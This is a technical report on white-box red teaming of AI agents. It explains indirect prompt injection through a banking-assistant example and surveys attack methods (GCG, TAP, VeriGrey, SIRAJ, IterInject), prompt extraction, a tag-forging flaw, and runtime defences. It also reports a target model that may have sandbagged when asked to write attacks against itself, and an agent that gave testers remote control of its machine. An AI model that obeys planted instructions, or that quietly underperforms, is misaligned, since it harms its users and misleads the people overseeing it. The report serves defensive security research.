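# White-box red teaming of AI agents and its use in runtime defences

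## What an agent consists of and how much a tester can see

White-box red teaming of an AI agent is a security test in which the tester attacks the agent using inside knowledge of its instructions, its program code, the records of its earlier runs, or the language model at its core. The agent's owner usually runs or commissions the test to find and fix weaknesses before an outsider exploits them. The practice comes from ordinary computer security, where a red team is a friendly group that plays the attacker. The test's findings can also be used in runtime defences, protections that act while the agent is working.

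An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. In this report, attacks come from an outside person, either directly or through text the person has planted where the agent will read it. The report does not cover agents that pursue aims of their own.

### The parts of an agent

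*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of test tasks for a banking assistant. In one task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's aims in the same set is to make the assistant send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Suppose the attacker has inserted a few lines of instructions into the bill file.

The program surrounding the model first assembles a text containing the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions on the assistant's role and rules), a description of each tool and its arguments, and the user's request. The model processes this text and proposes a tool call, such as opening a file. It cannot open the file itself, so the program runs the call and adds the file's contents to the text. The model then uses the longer text to propose the next call, which might be a payment with an account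 number and an amount. This cycle, called the planning loop, continues until the model produces a final answer for the user.

The harm a wrong proposal can do depends largely on the program's permissions, which are the actions its credentials allow. The bank may accept any payment from the assistant, or it may ask the customer to confirm large ones. Many agents also have a memory that carries text from one session to the next, such as notes on past payees. The record of a single run, called a trace, contains what the agent read, any reasoning the program recorded, and the tools the agent called and the arguments it passed to them.

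The planted lines enter the text when the program adds the file's contents to it. They then appear alongside the owner's rules and the user's request, and as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the model follows the planted lines, it proposes a payment to the attacker, and the bank receives an ordinary order from an authorised customer. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working, to divert it from its user's task. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the users themselves try to get around the model developer's rules.

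The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts indirect injections by the damage they do. An attack on availability would stop the agent from paying the bill, one on integrity would make it pay the wrong account, and one on privacy would make it send the customer's bank statements to a stranger.

Planted text can cause harm without triggering any forbidden action. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm built a fictional travel assistant. In the scenario, a hotel owner added a false official notice to the hotel's own database record, claiming that every other hotel in town had lost its licence. When a user later asked which hotels had rooms, the assistant repeated the claim as fact. Every tool call was legitimate, and the misled user never met the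 hotel owner.

### Four kinds of runtime defence

The easiest protection to add is a further instruction in the prompt. The owner can have the program put markers around all tool output and tell the model to ignore instructions between them, or have it repeat the user's request after each tool call. Both methods leave the decision with the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, warns in its AI Exchange's *AI security testing* that a control which exists only in a system prompt is not enforced against injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past both methods in more than 95% of cases once they had adapted their attacks to them.

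A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that scans text for signs of an attack and stops the run when it finds any. Where it scans matters as much as how accurate it is. Milliman tested a commercial detector on the travel assistant, scanning only the user's message, and reports that it blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. The detector's maker, DeepKeep, had also carried out the attacks, so it had an interest in the result. In the bill example, a detector that scanned only the user's message would find an innocent request to pay a bill, so it would have to scan the file as well to catch the attack.

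A third option is to check the actions the model proposes and leave the text alone. *StepGuard* (2026) runs a guard model just before each tool call to stop bad calls. Simpler versions use fixed rules on which tools the agent may call, with what arguments and how often. In the bill example, the check would compare the account number in the proposed payment with the payee's real one. This works only if the real number is available from a source other than the file the attacker edited.

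Owners can also limit what the agent is able to do by withholding tools, capping payments or blocking connections to unknown internet addresses. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted content and loses access to the rest. Attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of cases. The method works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker needs to write or send something. It fails when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of their test cases. Paying the bill is a task of this kind, because the same tool can pay the thief. Blocking unknown internet addresses would not help, because the money leaves through the bank's own interface. A cap on the amount, or a list of approved payees that the model cannot change, would at least limit the loss.

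### Two meanings of "white-box"

The term "white-box" has one meaning in machine learning and another in software security, and studies of agents draw on both fields.

In machine learning, "white-box" refers to access to the model. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights (the numbers set by training), can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output, so an attacker can use it to guide a search for harmful inputs. In the middle setting, black-box with logits, the attacker sends inputs and receives the scores that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. In the generation-only setting, the attacker sees only the finished reply.

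In software security, "white box" refers to the whole system. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* describes a method that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure and implementation of the thing being tested. NIST's *gray box testing* requires only some of this knowledge. Neither entry mentions weights or gradients.

A test can be white-box in one sense and black-box in the other. A company that builds its assistant on a rented model can read all of its own code, prompts, permissions and traces, but not the model's weights. A security engineer would call its test white-box, while a machine learning researcher would call it black-box. Someone who downloads an openly published model is in the opposite position, able to compute every gradient without knowing how a particular bank has deployed the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI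 Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by calling access to source code, documentation and deployment details "outside-the-box" access. Vassilev and colleagues instead define white-box attacks broadly, including attacks that take account of the defences in place. Including these attacks matters for agents because knowing how a detector works may help an attacker more than knowing the model's weights.

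| What the tester has | What it allows | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only: send inputs, read replies | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model, search by trial and error | Black-box |
| Chat plus the model's output scores | Search guided by how close each attempt came | Black-box with logits for Nasr and colleagues; grey-box for Casper and colleagues |
| The tool list, or the sequence of tool calls | Attacks that name the agent's real tools and sit where the agent will read them | Grey-box |
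| Code, system prompt, configuration, permissions, traces, design of the defences | Review of permission checks, direct tests of each protection on its own, attacks aimed at a known defence | White-box in software security; mostly outside-the-box for Casper and colleagues |
| Weights, internal states and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms, further training to expose dormant abilities | White-box in machine learning |

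The last two rows describe different kinds of access, and a tester may have either without the other. Readers therefore learn little about a study from the term "white-box" unless they are also told what the attacker could see.

### Should a test assume an informed attacker?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models. They assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has ample computing power, so that the attacker's ignorance does not make the defence look stronger than it is. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

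For agents, the assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because they tend to leak their internals. NIST's taxonomy lists prompt extraction as a separate class of attack. In the exercise on Milliman's travel assistant, DeepKeep's testers had only the public interface, yet a polite follow-up question made the assistant return its database query and internal calls. Milliman also relays CodeWall's account of a February 2026 break-in at McKinsey, in which an autonomous AI agent used a well-known kind of database flaw to obtain 95 system prompts from the firm's internal AI platform. That report is second-hand, and Milliman and DeepKeep both stand to gain from concern about agent security. Still, an owner who relies on a prompt staying secret has to assume that all of these routes are closed.

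Inside access also lets testers test parts separately. A tester at the chat window cannot study a filter apart from the model behind it, as Casper and colleagues note, and so may not learn which of the two stopped an attack. OWASP recommends sending made-up tool calls straight to the layer that enforces permissions, without the model. Prompt-based tools cannot do this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, does not natively model an agent's state, authorisation or tool execution. Such a tool can show that a model would agree to a forbidden payment, but not whether the payment would go through.

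The case for black-box tests is that they are realistic and largely independent of the system's owner. Most attackers start with only the public interface, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit. The same method works whatever the system's internals, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A review of source code can't guarantee this, because the running system may differ from the code the owner hands over. Testers who need only a public interface can also examine a product whose maker is unwilling to cooperate, although they often need some help from the owner to plant text in the documents an agent reads.

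In a black-box test, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, because it shows that the agent has a weakness outsiders can reach through its public interface. A failed attack may mean that the agent is sound, or that the tester lacked time, luck or a leaked prompt. An owner who wants to repair an agent learns more from an attack by someone with inside knowledge of it.

### Attack success rate and benign utility

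Most of the studies report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker's goal is achieved:

attack success rate = attacks that reach the attacker's goal ÷ attacks tried

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it:

benign utility = ordinary tasks completed ÷ ordinary tasks tried

An assistant that completes 40 of 50 ordinary tasks and falls for 20 of 50 attacks has a benign utility of 80% and an attack success rate of 40%. If its owner adds a detector that stops the run whenever a file contains anything resembling an instruction, no attack succeeds, but the assistant completes only 15 tasks because bills and emails are full of instructions. The attack success rate of 0% doesn't show that benign utility has fallen to 30%. Benign utility alone is just as misleading, because a better system prompt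 could raise it to 86%, or 43 completed tasks, while the same 20 attacks still succeed.

The attack success rate can also fall because a model is less capable. Suppose the owner swaps in a weaker model that tries to follow the planted instructions in the same 20 cases but fails to carry them out in half of them. The rate falls to 20%, although the assistant resists no more attacks than before. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

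The same agent can also have very different attack success rates depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per test case, where one successful attempt is enough. If an attack works in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. Some studies also report utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing harm. This measure also reflects attacks that only stop the agent from working.

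### AgentDojo, a shared test bed

The bill task comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. Many later studies of attacks and defences use it. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own tools, invented data, user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task in a setting with every goal in that setting. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which give 144 test cases. The four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 test cases.

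The attack text goes into marked places in the data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark also records the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and this inside knowledge lets a tester put the attack where the agent will certainly read it. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. The designers chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

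Their main attack in 2024 was a generic message telling the agent to carry out another task before the user's. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised this only to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. This suggests that a little inside knowledge barely helps an attacker and that a wrong guess makes the attack much less effective. But names are a very limited form of inside knowledge, and this attacker knew nothing about the prompt or the defences. Results also varied widely by setting. In the Slack tasks, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, 92% of attacks succeeded.

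Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of task and attack. A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare if the attacks are also the same, but often they are not. AgentDojo comes with a few static attacks, which are fixed in advance and the same for every defence. Its designers expected others to add adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises against the defence being tested. A low success rate for the static attacks is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

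The simulated world is also simpler than a real one. The agent starts each task with a clean context, so the 2024 version of the benchmark cannot test an injection that takes effect only during a later request. *StepGuard* adds a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some outside content in AgentDyn contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence that discards every third-party instruction would reduce the agent's utility.

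## Experiments on what inside knowledge adds to an attack

The cleanest way to measure how much a piece of inside knowledge helps an attacker is to attack the same agent twice, with the same method and number of attempts, and provide that knowledge only the second time. Few experiments do this; most compare two complete attack programs that differ in their access to the agent, but also in how they write attacks, which language model they use and how many attempts they get. If one program does much better, the difference in access may explain little of the gap.

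### Model weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG looks for a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The search tries to lower the loss

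L(x) = −log P(y* | x)

where x is everything the model reads, including the attacker's string, and y* is the chosen sentence. For the banking assistant, y* might be a sentence agreeing to make the payment.

Tokens are discrete, so GCG cannot slide smoothly towards a better string. It represents the token at each position as a row of numbers with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. It then computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to those entries. Replacing token a with token b at position i should change the loss by about

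g(i, b) − g(i, a)

This estimate is linear, and replacing a token is a large change, so it is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist replacements. It builds a batch of strings, each with one replacement from the shortlist, and runs the model on all of them to get their true losses. The string with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues published in *Tree of Attacks* (2024), does not need the target's weights. It uses two extra language models, an attacker and an evaluator. The attacker writes several variations of each starting text, the program tries them all on the target, and the evaluator scores each one. The program keeps only the best, and the attacker uses the scores and the target's responses to write new variations of them. Partial progress raises a text's score, so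 a text that makes the assistant open the payment tool with the wrong account number is kept over one that the assistant ignores.

In June 2026, three researchers at ETH Zurich compared the two methods in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, 20 from each of its four settings. Their version of GCG placed 15 adjustable tokens on each side of a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Each search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 candidate strings. For TAP, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the attacks and the smaller GPT-5-mini graded them. Each search began from three starting points and ran for five rounds, keeping at most eight attacks per round and producing three variations of each, which allows roughly a hundred attack texts. The team ran four searches with each method and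 tried every resulting text six times.

The experiments also varied what the attacker knew about the user. In one version, the attacker knew the exact task and wrote a text for it. In the other, it practised on 18 pairs and then wrote a single text to reuse across many tasks. The attack success rates below are shares of all trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Method | Attacker knows the exact task | One text for many tasks |
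|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 36.6% | 10.7% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, the method that didn't use weights did almost twice as well as GCG. Its searches were also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single task, against 1.5 hours for GCG on an Nvidia H200 processor, and 2.4 hours for a reusable text, against 21.9. These times are not a fair measure of total computing, because GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's servers.

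However, the two attacks differ in more than their access to the model. TAP had help from a far more capable model than the one under attack, while GCG did not. When GPT-5-mini wrote TAP's reusable texts instead, they succeeded less than half as often as GCG's. TAP's test was also black-box only with respect to the model. It was grey-box with respect to the agent as a whole, because the team assumed that both attackers knew the agent's prompt format and tools, and after each attempt TAP's attacker saw which tools the agent had called.

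In a smaller experiment on the Slack and office tasks, the same team compared GCG with an otherwise identical version that picked replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. The random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient version in about 25%, so the gradient gave no measurable benefit here. The random version still used the model's output probabilities to decide which string to keep, so this result does not show that an attacker could do equally well with access only to the model's finished replies.

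The team's explanation is that the loss rises and falls too irregularly for local gradients to be a good guide, and that how an injection is framed matters more than its exact tokens. Nasr and colleagues likewise found gradient methods the weakest they tried on AgentDojo. GCG also has a weakness specific to agents, since a string can reach a very low loss by making the model promise a payment that it never makes. This can happen because the ETH Zurich team optimised its strings to produce a sentence of agreement rather than the exact tool call, which worked even less well as a target (about 5% against 13% in a smaller test).

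Attackers can't compute gradients on closed models, so they have to hope that strings from an open model will transfer. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% of trials on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP attacked GPT-5 directly and succeeded in just under 5% of trials, although its reusable texts worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

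GCG is only one way to use weights, so a poor result for it with modest budgets does not settle their value. UDora (2025), by Jiawei Zhang, Shuang Yang and Bo Li, uses model access to hijack the reasoning an agent produces before it acts. Reasoning is a sensible target because the model reads its earlier reasoning when it picks the next tool call. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) write in *SIRAJ* that UDora inserts strings found by optimisation and needs white-box access to the underlying model. They consider such access impractical for most testers.

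Weights can also help to explain why an attack works. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 AgentDojo runs on the open model Qwen3.5-27B and measured attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more or less influence to each earlier token. In layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64, successful injections received markedly more attention than failed ones. Blocking attention to the planted text in those layers stopped 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones, but these numbers are too small to be sure which layers matter most. The paper suggests reducing attention to untrusted text as a runtime defence, which an owner with the weights can do but an outsider cannot. The strongest reduction tested stopped only 10 of the 28 attacks.

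### The user's task and the sequence of tool calls

The ETH Zurich results suggest that knowing the user's exact task can make up for a weaker attacker. As an attacker, GPT-5 did equally well with and without that knowledge, but GPT-5-mini succeeded in 36.6% of trials with it and 10.7% without. The comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because a reusable text is also harder to write. Blunt commands that claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal content of the document or presented the attacker's goal as a step the user's task required.

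*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, March 2026) built a testing program around that second kind of disguise by adapting grey-box fuzzing. A conventional fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs, tracks which branches of the code each one reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new branches to alter them further. Tracking code branches reveals little about an agent, because the same code runs whichever action the model chooses, so VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead.

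The loop begins with a pool of stock injection texts, one for each of the attacker's goals. VeriGrey runs the agent on each text and stores the tool sequences that result. It then picks a text from the pool and sets the number of new versions to make, adding one if the text led to a new tool, one if it led to a new step from one tool to another, and one if the whole sequence was new. A language model writes the new versions. Its prompt contains the failed text, the tools the agent called and a guess at the user's task, with instructions to make the attacker's goal look essential to that task. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging. VeriGrey runs the agent on each version and saves any that succeed. A version that fails goes back into the pool if it produced a tool sequence not seen before.

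If a planted bill makes the banking assistant look up its list of payees but not send any money, VeriGrey would keep the text, because the look-up may be the first half of a successful attack. A tester who sees only the final reply would count it as a failure. In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues tried to steal private login keys through Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent twice accepted the planted instructions but failed to carry them out, trying a different command each time, and a later attempt succeeded.

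The summary of the VeriGrey paper reports "33% additional efficacy" over a black-box baseline on AgentDojo, meaning 33 percentage points. With GPT-4.1 behind the agent, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals, compared with 37.7% for the baseline, a relative increase of about 88%. The gains were smaller with the other two models, at 14.1 points with Qwen-3 235B and 10.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these figures count a goal as achieved if any one of up to 100 runs achieves it, so they are not comparable with the per-trial success rates in the ETH Zurich study.

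Tool sequences account for only part of the 33 points. Zhang and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves, modelling it on AgentVigil, an earlier program whose code was not public. Their baseline ignores tool sequences, but it also lacks context bridging and just asks a language model for a new injection. To separate the two effects, the team switched off one VeriGrey feature at a time. VeriGrey achieved 59.6% of goals without the tool-sequence feedback, a loss of 11.1 points, and 44.0% without context bridging, a loss of 26.7. Most of the advantage came from writing better injections based on a guess about the user's task, a kind of knowledge that many outsiders could also have.

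The 11.1-point gain is still good evidence that watching tool calls helps, because the target, the attacking model, the way of writing attacks and the limit of 100 runs all stayed the same. As one would expect, the gain was largest on the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which usually take more steps. Feedback added 21.7 points on those goals, compared with 9.0 on easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran both programs on Gemini CLI with ten goals of their own. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline six. They then tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons from a public registry, using VeriGrey to rewrite ten add-ons that security scanners had flagged. Only one of the original add-ons triggered its malicious behaviour. After up to 20 test runs each, eight to ten of the rewritten ones did, depending on the model behind the assistant. The OpenClaw test did not include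 a black-box fuzzer, so it measures how well the whole program works but not how much the tool sequences contributed.

### The tool list

A list of an agent's tools lets a tester work out in advance what could go wrong. Zhou and colleagues published SIRAJ, which they developed at Microsoft, in October 2025. They describe it as black-box because it never uses the model's weights, but it does use the tool descriptions and the agent's traces, so a software tester would call it grey-box.

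SIRAJ starts from a broad category of harm, such as leaking private data, and the definitions of the agent's tools. A language model first lists specific harms that those tools make possible. An agent with email and a file store, for example, could send someone's password to a stranger. For each specific harm, the model then writes several test cases, each with a user request, the contents of the simulated accounts and the tool calls that would lead to the harm. SIRAJ gives the model the cases it has already written and requires each new one to differ from them, either in its sequence of tool calls or in whether the danger comes from planted content or from a user who asks for the harmful act directly.

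Zhou and colleagues claim a 2 to 2.5-fold gain in coverage. For tool calls, they produced 30 test cases for each agent and category of harm, had GPT-5 identify the tool sequence in each, and counted the different sequences. SIRAJ averaged 28.4, about 1.8 times the 15.6 averaged by a simpler generator that wrote each case independently. Listing specific harms first, without showing the model its earlier cases, gave 18.3, so most of the improvement came from showing it those cases.

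The 2.5-fold figure is for the number of different harms, and it is harder to reproduce. The simpler generator covered an average of 6.68 harms. SIRAJ listed only six in the main experiment, so it showed no gain there. The gain appears when SIRAJ lists more harms, up to 15, but even 15 distinct harms would be only about 2.2 times the simpler generator's average.

Neither figure measures the value of knowing the tool list, because the simpler generator worked from the same tools. Both are also counts of what the test cases were meant to do. Zhou and colleagues compared these plans with real unsafe runs of an agent based on GPT-5-mini and found that the agent had completed the whole predicted sequence in 63.5% of cases. The method is good for planning a broad test, but a broader plan does not by itself find more weaknesses.

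### Traces and diagnoses of failed attacks

A second experiment in the SIRAJ paper does vary the attacker's access. In both versions, the attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, had three attempts at each test case. In one, it saw only its earlier attempts and a notice that they had failed. In the other, it also saw the agent's actions and responses. Among the cases the agent had at first refused, the extra information raised the success rate from 37.8% to 45.6% against GPT-5-mini, from 47.3% to 52.2% against GPT-5 and from 49.6% to 55.8% against OpenAI's o4-mini.

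The gain of 5 to 8 points is probably an upper limit on what hidden traces contributed, because the added information also included the agent's ordinary replies, which anyone using its public interface would see. Training made a larger difference than the traces did. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first on DeepSeek-R1's successful attacks and then by trial and error, which raised its success rate against GPT-5-mini from 25.9% to 49.7%.

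IterInject, from May 2026, tries to use each failed attack to improve the next one. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can watch the agent's actions and tool results but doesn't know its system prompt or the user's request. After each attempt, fixed rules label the outcome as a success, a partial success, a detected attack or an ignored one. The label comes with a short description of what happened, such as which words in the reply pointed to a refusal. A language model uses both to rewrite the attack, along with the history of earlier attempts, which helps it avoid repeating mistakes. The new version needs a better disguise if the agent detected the last one, and has to be more insistent if the agent ignored it.

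On 510 AgentDojo cases, IterInject had a 47.8% success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 32.9% for the benchmark's stock attacks and 39.2% for Chen and colleagues' own reconstruction of AgentVigil. IterInject was 3.4 points ahead of AgentVigil on two of the other three models and 0.7 points behind on the third. The two programs differ in their starting texts, feedback and rewriting method. Their budgets may also differ, since AgentVigil had seven rounds of three variations per case, while IterInject could apply its seven rounds to each of ten disguises.

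Chen and colleagues removed parts of IterInject to see what each contributed, using InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They never removed only the diagnosis, so the value of the labels remains unknown. Adding the history of past attempts helped with longer attacks, raising the success rate for finding private data and sending it out from 34.4% to 60.2%. It made little difference for single harmful actions (66.7% against 69.2%).

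The same paper contains a rare test of how much knowing a system prompt helps an attacker. Chen and colleagues attacked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running with the model MiniMax-M2.1 and with every tool call approved automatically. They intercepted the program's traffic to learn its system prompt and message formats, and designed 12 disguises to fit them. They tried these and 27 general disguises on nine goals. Leaving out the easiest goal, which was to make the agent repeat a phrase, the tailored disguises succeeded in 8 of 96 combinations of disguise and goal (8.3%) and the general ones in 5 of 216 (2.3%). This difference rests on only 13 successes, and the tailored disguises may simply have been better written. A general disguise also gave the best result on eight of the nine goals, though there were more than twice as many general disguises.

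### The target's own account of a failure

Besides reading traces, an owner can ask the agent why an attack failed. Kang, Rawls and colleagues tried this in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (October 2026). They split each round of an attack between a critic, which explains why the last attempt failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. Either job can go to a separate session of the language model or to the session that has just resisted the attack, which still holds its instructions, the tool results and, in some systems, its reasoning. Within each comparison, the target, critic and proposer all used the same model, so a stronger attacking model cannot explain the differences in results.

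With a separate critic and a separate proposer, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. When the target's own session acted as critic, the rate rose to 63.2%. The gain was larger for indirect prompt injection (49.4% to 56.8%) than for harmful requests from the user (73.1% to 76.0%). Kang and colleagues argue that failures of indirect attacks depend more on tool results and the state of the accounts, details that a separate critic has to reconstruct from a transcript.

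They then removed the reasoning from the target's session, leaving the rest of the record in place, before asking the target for its criticism. Success against Anthropic's Opus 4.7 fell from 31% to 17% for indirect attacks and from 42% to 25% for direct ones. Against GPT-5.1, it fell from 82% to 67% for indirect attacks and from 71% to 65% for direct ones. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a particular kind of inside access helps, because only the reasoning changed and success fell in all four tests. OpenAI's automated attacker also has access to its target's reasoning. Someone who can only plant a file cannot question the agent afterwards, so the advantage belongs mainly to the owner's testers.

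When the target's session also wrote the next attack, success fell to 46.2%, and the share of tasks in which the model refused rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, since GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own agent toolkit refused just 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate on direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model complies but does the work badly, though they do not claim that the model intended it.

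### Which comparisons isolate access

The table separates the comparisons that mainly vary access from those that change several things at once.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with gradients or with random choice | Target, steps, candidates per step | Access to gradients | About 8 points lower with gradients |
| VeriGrey with or without feedback | Target, attacking model, writing method, 100 runs | Use of tool sequences | 11.1 points higher |
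| SIRAJ's attacker with or without traces | Target, attacking model, three attempts | View of actions and replies | 5 to 8 points higher |
| Target as critic, with or without reasoning | Target, models, separate proposer | View of reasoning | 6 to 17 points higher |
| TAP or GCG | Target, test cases | Access to weights, search method, help from GPT-5, computing | About 21 points higher for TAP |
| VeriGrey or its baseline | Target, attacking model, 100 runs | Use of tool sequences, writing method | 11 to 33 points higher |
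| IterInject or AgentVigil | Target, rewriting model, test cases | Starting texts, feedback, rewriting method, possibly attempts | From 0.7 points lower to 8.6 higher |
| Tailored or general disguises | Target, rewriting model, limit on rounds | Knowledge of the system prompt, wording | 6 points higher |

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against indirect prompt injection, with and without knowledge of its design. The comparisons above do not vary what the attacker knows about a defence.

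## Weaknesses found by code review and security assessment

The experiments above measure how often an attack succeeds. In a code review or security assessment, testers look for faults in a finished product and demonstrate what an attacker could do with them. A single break-in proves that a fault exists and often reveals its cause, but it is little evidence of how common the fault is. Testers choose products because they are popular, exposed to the internet or owned by a paying client, and none of the studies below drew a random sample of agents. The number of faults found also depends on where and how long testers look, so it is not a failure rate.

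The weaknesses are in the prompts that hold an agent's rules, the planning that turns a request into tool calls, and the permissions for those calls.

### Rules and outside text in the prompt

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The most common safeguard was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The testers regularly got past it by making their requests sound legitimate, for example by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of the machine it was running on.

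Coding agents are a particular problem for judge models, which have to approve routine commands such as installing a package or running tests. If an attacker wrote the package or the tests, the command runs the attacker's code. The judge can't detect this if it sees only the command.

Outside text can also end up in a part of the prompt that the model treats as more trustworthy. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a program that scans agents' source code and flags code that inserts user input into the system prompt, where the owner's rules are. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, found a related fault in STRIX, an agent that tests other systems for weaknesses. STRIX marks the start and end of each tool result with text tags instead of using the model provider's own format for tool calls. If a tool result contains the closing tag, the marked section ends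 early and the model receives the rest as though the user had written it.

Anyone who can read the code that assembles the prompt can see this fault directly. Developers can fix it by using the provider's format or by making the program neutralise any tags inside a tool result. Either change stops an outsider from forging a user's message, although the model may still obey instructions in a correctly marked result.

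### Planning and tool descriptions

An agent can choose a harmful action even when nothing it reads is deceptive. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) test for this with *INTENTEST*, a program also known as TAI3. Their tests involve no attacker. The tester can read the documentation for the agent's tools and see its tool calls, but otherwise treats the agent as a black box.

The program sends the agent three kinds of request. The agent should carry out a valid request correctly, reject or question an invalid one, and ask for details when a request leaves out something essential. Feng and colleagues illustrate all three with a smart lock whose tool takes a guest's name, a start time, an end time and a setting for permanent access. They used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

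- The user asked for one hour of access for a guest the next morning. The agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist.
- The user asked for access every week, which the lock does not support. The agent gave the guest permanent access.
- The user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving any hours. The agent granted the whole day.

To find such errors systematically, the program divides the possible values of each tool argument into valid, invalid and underspecified ones, then splits these into smaller groups that the agent should handle the same way. For a month given as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, 0 and 13 are invalid, and "last month" is underspecified because it depends on the context. A simplified version of the form for the lock has 14 groups. A language model writes one ordinary request for each group. The program then rewords each request repeatedly and discards any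 version that a language model judges to have changed the meaning.

Running an agent on every version would be slow, so a small language model first estimates which wordings are the most confusing. The score for a reworded request u′ is

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁)

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the tokens of a statement of what the user really wants. A low score means that the small model has trouble recovering the user's intention from the new wording, and the program tries those versions on the agent first. It also stores the rewording strategies that caused errors, sorted by type of argument, and reuses them on later requests.

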